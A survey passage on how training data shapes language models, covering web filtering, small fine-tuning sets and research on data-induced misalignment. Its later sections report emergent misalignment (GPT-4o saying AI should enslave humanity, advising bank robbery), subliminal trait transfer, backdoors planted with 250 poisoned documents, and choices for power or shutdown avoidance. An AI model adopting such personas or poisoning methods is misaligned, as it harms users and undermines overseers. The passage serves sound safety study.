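Researchers trained models on each kind of rewritten text alone, and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds rewritten. Mixtures did better than either rewritten or natural text alone, but the best proportion changed with compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the largest sizes tested, their fits for the question-and-answer format give a loss of about 2.43 for the two-thirds mixture and 2.56 for the one-third mixture. At the size of Llama 3.1, the one-third mixture does better, with a loss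 of about 1.66 compared with 1.72. This reversal is an extrapolation, and the differences are small.

Rewriting can also introduce systematic errors that may not show up in the loss. The errors on ordinary web pages come from millions of writers, but a single rewriting model may make the same mistake on thousands of pages.

Code is another source of extra text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, adding Python code to scarce English text helped as much as having up to twice as many tokens, even on tests that involved no programming.

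### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute needs a filter. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and made five filtered versions of it. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach after any amount of training.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share left | Tokens (millions) |
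|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | At least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Classified as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Pass all three filters above and similar rules | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM | Also pass deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 |

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at the smallest compute budgets and the best at the largest. The models ranged from 15 million to one billion parameters, and the longest runs reached about 100 billion tokens, or 150 passes over the full sample. The smallest model did worse on the unfiltered sample than on the four largest of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger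 models reached that point in fewer steps.

The researchers averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written educational text. None of these resembles raw web pages, so the tests should have favoured the filters. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

DCLM's filter may have done worse only because 14 million tokens are far too few for a model with a billion parameters. The researchers therefore tested it with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. This is good evidence that the discarded pages contain something useful, but not that they are as useful as the pages DCLM keeps, because the unfiltered sample still had almost seven times as much text.

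When the researchers added junk to the sample, small models had more trouble with shuffled documents than with random strings, perhaps because the strings are easier to tell apart from real text. Adding 20% random strings even improved results slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest the strings may have acted as regularisation, discouraging the model from memorising its small dataset.

Their linear model gives a precise version of the explanation that large models have room for both good and bad text. Suppose the data contains k tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and the model can represent only r independent patterns. If r is at least k, the model can learn every task, and the junk does no harm. If r is smaller, even the best possible model has an extra error of

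σ²(r+1) + … + σ²(k)

The σ values, ordered from largest to smallest, roughly measure how much each task matters in the data, which depends partly on how common the task is. A small model trained mostly on junk may therefore use its capacity on a common but useless task and fail to learn a rare but useful one. Removing the junk would help that model, while a larger model could learn both tasks.

Extra capacity doesn't solve the problem of false statements. The paper's appendix treats a large model as a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of the votes on a question that favour the right answer. Let f be the filter's chance of keeping a wrong example divided by its chance of keeping a right one. Filtering then reduces the loss on that question by

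−log(p + (1 − p) × f)

If the votes are evenly split and the filter is half as likely to keep a wrong example as a right one (f = 0.5), the loss falls by 0.29. If 93% of the votes are right, roughly the share in the count of astronomy documents, even a perfect filter reduces the loss by only 0.07. If f is above 1, filtering makes the model worse. Quality classifiers respond largely to style, so f may be close to 1 for well-written falsehoods, and filtering would then do little to reduce their share of the data.

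### How much compute the unfiltered web would need

Because 670 million tokens is a tiny sample, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, this time comparing the unfiltered pool only with RefinedWeb. For a model with one billion parameters, the unfiltered pool began to outperform RefinedWeb after about one pass at 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, the largest unfiltered pool never outperformed RefinedWeb. With a larger pool, it therefore takes both more training and a larger model before filtering stops helping.

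They extrapolated these results to the full 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both times, they predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 operations. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

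The two methods agree on compute but describe very different models, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. At 10^30 operations, four passes over the pool would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and make some 40 passes. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, based on at most five model sizes. So 10^30 is a very rough estimate, and it applies only to RefinedWeb, a much looser filter than DCLM's.

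The full pool may also contain much less distinct text than the experiments suggest, because a small random sample contains few of the pool's duplicates. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change the conclusion, but near-duplicates made up more than half of the web text that Reflection sorted for Beam.

The researchers list other limits. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, and the researchers think such models may be less stable when trained on bad text. They didn't test what happens after fine-tuning or other later training. Their pool also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text, which is now more common on the web.

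### Beam's tests at intermediate scale

Reflection tested which filter works best at different model sizes within a practical range. Its test models for Beam used between 300 million and 6 billion parameters per token. Short test runs normally use mostly fresh text, which makes a strict filter look better than it would in a long run that has to repeat its data. Reflection avoided this by shrinking the available text in proportion to the length of each run, so that the number of passes through the text stayed about the same at every model size.

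Reflection then trained models on only the best few of its twenty quality tiers of English web text, repeating the data more when it kept fewer tiers. The top three tiers gave the best results at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest. Beam was much larger than any of these models, so Reflection kept nine tiers, although it hadn't tested that choice at full scale.

Since the number of passes was about the same at every size, heavier repetition can't explain the shift. Either larger models learn more from medium-quality text, as Mohri and colleagues' explanation would predict, or repeated text harms their performance more. Both would favour a looser filter for a larger model. But Reflection's results don't support training on the raw web, because deduplication and rules had already removed 85% of the English text before Reflection divided it into tiers.

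### Choosing a filter for a fixed budget

A developer can start by calculating how many passes over the data a filter would require. The table below shows this number for DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, and what those passes are worth as estimated with the repetition formula.

| Compute (operations) | Training tokens (trillions) | Passes over DCLM | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
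|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10^25 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 10^26 | 18 | 4.8 | 17 |
| 10^27 | 58 | 15 | 39 |
| 10^28 | 183 | 48 | 58 |

Up to about 10^25 operations, DCLM's strict filtering causes almost no loss from repetition, and an even stricter filter might be better. At 10^26, repetition wastes about 9% of the training tokens, which a good filter can plausibly make up for. At 10^27, it wastes a third, and looser filtering or new text becomes much more attractive. Developers who train small models for longer reach this point with less compute. Beam's pretraining took only about 3 × 10^24 operations, but its 23.8 trillion training tokens would have required more than six passes over DCLM.

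A developer with a fixed compute budget should still filter, but choose how strictly based on that budget instead of copying the setting from a smaller model. The developer can run tests at several model sizes, with the same number of passes over the data as the final run, to see whether the best share of text to keep grows with size. If it does, the final run should probably keep a larger share than worked best in the largest test.

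It is also worth looking for good text outside the usual web datasets before accepting worse pages or repeating the data many more times. Reflection converted large numbers of PDF documents into text and found that improving their quality helped about as much as adding more of them. It saw no clear diminishing returns from adding more high-quality documents within the range it tested.

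## How many demonstrations fine-tuning needs

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but developers have turned pretrained models into passable assistants with less than a million tokens of demonstrations. Whether so few are enough depends on what the model can already do.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early paper on InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on the pretrained model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts from customers and from the contractors themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, then trained the models further on rewards based on the contractors' comparisons of answers.

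The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Demonstrations don't fully explain this preference, because the small model had also been trained on rewards. Their effect is clearer in a comparison with versions of the large GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against a model of the same size fine-tuned only on the 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%.

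The likely reason is that public collections favour tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Why a few examples can be enough

A pretrained model that tends to follow a question with more questions still gives some probability to a careful answer. Every fine-tuning demonstration raises that probability, whatever its subject, so an example about omelettes also makes the model more likely to answer a question about tax. Facts don't transfer in this way, because a model can infer little about the date of one battle from the date of another. A model that lacks a thousand dates needs to see roughly a thousand of them.

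GPT-3 could already follow instructions to some extent without further training. Given a well-chosen prompt that included examples, it did about as well as the FLAN and T0 models.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general version of this idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews work that supports this. Comparisons of pretrained models with their chatbot versions found that much of the difference lay in a narrow set of stylistic tokens.

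### LIMA's thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a public collection. The questions varied widely, but the answers had a similar helpful tone.

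Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with leading systems of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 46% of cases against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a dataset built to imitate an OpenAI model.

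The test probably favoured LIMA somewhat. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts themselves, and 43 of the 50 prompts they analysed were close in format to a training example. On 20 prompts that were not, they rated 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% on the original 50. The samples are too small to tell whether LIMA is worse at unfamiliar tasks.

A follow-up experiment on conversation supports the hypothesis more strongly. LIMA's training data contained only single questions and answers, and in ten trial conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and trained the model again, only one of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model much about the world, so it presumably already had most of the ability to hold a conversation. A small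 set of harmful demonstrations can also have a large effect, changing how a model behaves on subjects far from their own.

A handful of examples was not enough to teach LIMA to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Its training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, each paired with a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, it recommended a sedating antihistamine. To recognise such requests, a model has to judge the user's intent as well as learn the right response format.

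Zhou and colleagues also varied the data for a smaller LLaMA model and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave scores about half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. But using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems that more data doesn't help, because all the added examples came from one source and helpfulness scores may not reflect improvements in accuracy.

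### Style without ability

Preference judgments can reward a good style even when the answer is wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The specialised models did far better on school mathematics and multi-step questions. Yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the LIMA-style model's mathematics answers, even though many were wrong. LIMA's results come from similar preference judgments, so they are better evidence of the model's style than of its accuracy.

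Imitation data carries the same risk on a larger scale. In 2023 several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

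The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT itself did when answering a second time. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

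A narrower dataset raised factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after training on broad ChatGPT conversations. After training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, it scored 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31. These examples probably taught the model to give short answers from knowledge it already had, rather than new facts. ChatGPT had generated the questions from ten seed examples, so few of them can have matched the test questions. Format may also explain part of the fall to 15, since Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the test.

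Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger pretrained model improved accuracy much more than adding imitation data, which consists of a stronger model's answers. They also warn that training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. A weak model trained on a strong model's answers could then become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Long reasoning from a thousand examples

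Mathematical reasoning looked like a harder case, because a pleasant tone doesn't make an answer correct. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used large-scale training on rewards to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In early 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) obtained similar behaviour with 1,000 and 817 demonstrations respectively. Each demonstration paired a problem, usually a hard one, with a detailed solution, and other AI models wrote most or all of the solutions.

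Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem math competition for strong American high-school students. The row for DeepSeek's data is for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained itself.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
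| s1, random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1, chosen set | 1,000 | 50.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1, full pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's data | 800,000 | 72.6% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| None | 0 | 16.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2% | Ye and colleagues |
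| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | Ye and colleagues |

The two teams' scores for the same model before fine-tuning differ by ten points, so comparisons between their results are unreliable. Even within s1, the full pool's lead over the chosen set is one problem, or 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

To choose their 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. Training on the chosen set took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full pool. But they first had to generate solutions for all 59,000 questions, so using fewer examples mainly reduced training time. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 examples from tens of millions of problems.

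Correct answers seem to matter less in these demonstrations than one would expect. An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen s1 solutions correct. The quality of the reasoning matters more. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels, according to how well they explained and checked their steps. Models trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst. NuminaMath's solutions also show their steps, but Ye and colleagues blame uncurated reasoning for the damage that dataset did.

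Both teams think the reasoning ability was already present after pretraining and that the examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the s1 experiments, repeats this interpretation. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who also trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the LIMO examples. This older model is the same size, but its pretraining data contained less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. It reached 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. But the newer model's developer had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so it was trained on more demonstrations than the 817 in LIMO.

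### Gains from larger sets

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples still gave a much better model than s1's 1,000. The gap was small on MATH500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, where s1 scored 93.0% and DeepSeek's model 94.3%. On AIME the gap was 16 points, even after Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's score to 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning. Some of the gap may be because the solutions in the two training sets came from different models.

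*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of dataset size more carefully, in over 1,000 experiments on reasoning data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose clearly as the datasets grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. The researchers then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The table compares models trained on successive versions of the project's data.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
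|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the sources of the questions and the model that wrote the solutions also changed. The last step added only about 20% more examples but nearly 15 points on AIME 2025, so most of that gain probably came from better data. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a thousand examples are enough for a reasoning model.

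Selection still mattered in the large sets. Models trained on 31,600 examples from the best source of coding questions had an average score 17 points higher than those trained on as many from the worst. Using the best two sources instead of sixteen raised the average by about 5 points. Removing doubtful answers did not significantly improve results over keeping them all, which fits s1's success with so many wrong solutions. Guha and colleagues also enlarged datasets by collecting up to sixteen solutions to each question, which often worked as well as adding new questions.

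### When a small set is enough

A small set of demonstrations is enough when the model can already produce the desired behaviour and only has to do so more often. Teaching a model something it can't yet do takes many more, and using a better pretrained model may be cheaper. This explains why LIMA improved quickly in conversation, why broad imitation failed to add knowledge, and why there was a gap between the two Qwen models trained on LIMO.

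Reasoning often falls between these cases, because a model may be able to solve a problem but rarely manage it. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get the whole solution right 12% of the time. If it learns to check its work and each step becomes 98% reliable, that figure rises to 67%. At 99.5% per step, it is 90%. A thousand examples may be enough to teach the general habit of checking, while fixing the remaining errors, which depend on particular kinds of problem, may take many more. That would explain why s1 came close to DeepSeek's model on easier problems and fell well behind on AIME.

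Before paying for demonstrations, developers can get a rough idea of which case they face by giving the model a good prompt and letting it attempt each task many times. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. If correct answers appear, a few hundred well-chosen demonstrations are a sensible start, and developers can keep doubling the set while accuracy rises. The test should check whether the answers are correct, because people and AI judges may prefer the improved style long after accuracy stops improving.

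## How particular data changes a model's conduct

Large models can tolerate shuffled documents and random strings in their pretraining text, because such junk doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. But if every answer in a fine-tuning set has the same kind of fault, or most stories about AI describe a machine that deceives its makers, the model can learn that pattern and may apply it well outside the original subject. Researchers call a model aligned when it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned when it doesn't. Since 2025, several experiments have made models more or less aligned by changing a small part of their data.

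### Insecure code

In the best-known example, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw.

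According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

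Two control datasets help to explain the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code for users who wanted it for educational purposes. The answers in the second control had the same kind of flaw but implied something different about the person giving them, because someone who writes flawed code for a security class is being helpful, while someone who slips it into a stranger's program probably is not.

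The questions were likely to bring out bad behaviour, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from Alibaba.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight such fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. It then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The misalignment score counted only malicious intent and the promotion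 of illegal or unethical acts, so a harmless mistake would not have raised it.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on absurd ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss the subtle errors. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training and in a model that a grader rewarded for wrong answers.

According to Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues' work left it unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then raised or lowered the activity of each one and watched how the model's answers changed.

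Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

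The proposed explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to predict the words of many kinds of character, including malicious ones. When every demonstration contains bad advice, a shift towards a malicious character makes all 6,000 answers easier to predict, which lowers the loss. That character would also give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as bank robbery. The explanation also fits the educational control, where a helpful teacher would be just as likely to give the answers.

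*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Raising a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agents. The search shows what the features respond to, but not that leaving such stories out of pretraining would prevent emergent misalignment.

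In these experiments, good data can prevent or reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. Monitoring such features might therefore give developers an early warning.

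About 120 examples of secure code were enough to repair a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the model repaired this way still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data apparently suppressed the misaligned persona but left more of the tendency to write insecure code.

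AI models wrote nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. A real dataset with scattered, unintentional mistakes is therefore less dangerous than the most dramatic results suggest. Wang and colleagues warn that their easy fix may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

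### Traits passed through unrelated data

A reviewer could in principle find the insecure code by reading it, but Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also acquire a trait from data with no visible fault. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the sequences acquired the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) explains that this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning, occurred even after a filter had removed explicit references to the animal.

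The preference seems to change the teacher's choice of numbers slightly but consistently. Cloud and colleagues explain the effect mathematically, assuming that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, adjusting the student to match any of the teacher's outputs also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work, which found that instructing a teacher to have a preference is much like adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

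Researchers disagree about how closely related the teacher and student models must be for transfer to occur. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different random starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary because the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially arbitrary, and another network would not decode it in the same way. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the starting parameters, pretraining text, size and architecture, and concluded that teacher and student need not share any of them. One clear case of transfer without a shared starting point is enough to refute a strict requirement, although transfer may still be easier between closely related models.

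The student can also pick up a trait other than the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher's preference for one colour changed the student's preference for every other colour. Sometimes another colour gained more than the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known quirks could miss such changes.

Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that they also can't show whether the student comes to prefer owls or only mentions them more often. The same paper cites a more worrying result, in which hidden responses to a trigger passed from teacher to student. Machine-written text is now common in training data, and developers may need to check the model that wrote it as well as the text itself.

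### Planted documents

Outsiders can put text into a training set too, since much of it comes from web pages that anyone can edit. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents mattered far more than the percentage.

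Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the ordinary training documents. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. A backdoored model would write normally until a prompt contained the phrase, and then produce gibberish.

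The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference. In a control test, the models received the same prompts without the trigger, and their output remained coherent.

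Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a very narrow behaviour and, for most purposes, not very harmful. The researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has only had pretraining. They also resumed training an existing model to teach it to switch from English to German at a trigger, and fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But these experiments don't show that 250 web pages could give a model a lasting political bias or a hidden goal, or that the number needed stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

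The backdoors weren't necessarily permanent either. When the researchers continued to pretrain the language-switching models on clean text, the trigger slowly became less reliable. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents, but they had too few cases to explain why.

### Text about AI in pretraining

The web contains a lot of text about how AI systems behave, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on deception. A chatbot trained on this text may behave like the AIs described in it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each, most of them from DCLM.

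The researchers trained one version on the ordinary text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters from fiction. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. They trained the last two versions on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents. For one version, these documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, AI systems that behaved well.

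Each test question described such a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action was always useful for gaining power, avoiding shutdown or something similar. The machine-written documents covered the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in a second set, drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
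|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AI clearly had a large effect, which extended to situations they didn't describe. The evidence that bad stories make a model worse is weaker than it looks. Choosing at random would give the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and on the other questions the added stories changed nothing. Removing AI discussion provides better evidence, because it lowered the rate of misaligned choices in both sets of questions.

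All four models then went through the same later training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included stories of good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The stories lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

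These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and for each covered question, thousands of the added documents described similar situations. A model could learn which option a well-behaved AI picks in a story and still not behave well during a long task with real tools. The gap after later training may also reflect what that training covered, since its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous user requests rather than AI systems that seek power.

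### Short, popular posts

Training text can make a model worse even if it doesn't describe bad behaviour. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial social media posts damage a model, as some people fear they damage readers. They used a million public Twitter (now X) posts and defined junk in two ways.

Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and reposts, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or reposts. For the second definition, a language model sorted the posts by content, counting exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time. The researchers continued pretraining four chat models on junk, control posts or a mixture, then fine-tuned each on the same 5,000 instructions. Under the first definition,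 each dataset had only about 1.2 million tokens.

The results below are for Llama 3 8B, using the first definition. The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts. The last column shows how readily the model follows harmful instructions, so lower is better.

| Share of junk | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful instructions |
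|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

A model trained only on junk posts did much worse than one trained only on control posts. Its most common reasoning failure was skipping steps, perhaps because the junk posts were very short. Xing and colleagues report, though, that a post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did. Further fine-tuning and training on clean text repaired some of the damage but did not restore the original performance.

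At 20%, though, the junk had almost no effect. Under the second definition, the science and long-text scores were about as good with 80% junk as with none, and they dropped sharply only when every post was junk. The paper also reports higher narcissism and psychopathy scores on a personality questionnaire, but these results are hard to trust. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts, and under the second definition it was lower with 80% junk than with none.

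Xing and colleagues call the work a pilot study and limit their claims to Twitter posts and the models they tested. The study shows that briefly training a finished chatbot on nothing but popular posts can damage it, but not that the posts scattered through an ordinary pretraining set have the same effect.

### When more data dilutes the bad part

These studies suggest that the share of bad data is a poor predictor of its effect. Fewer than two tokens in a million were enough to create a backdoor, while insecure code had to make up most of a fine-tuning set before the model became even mildly misaligned.

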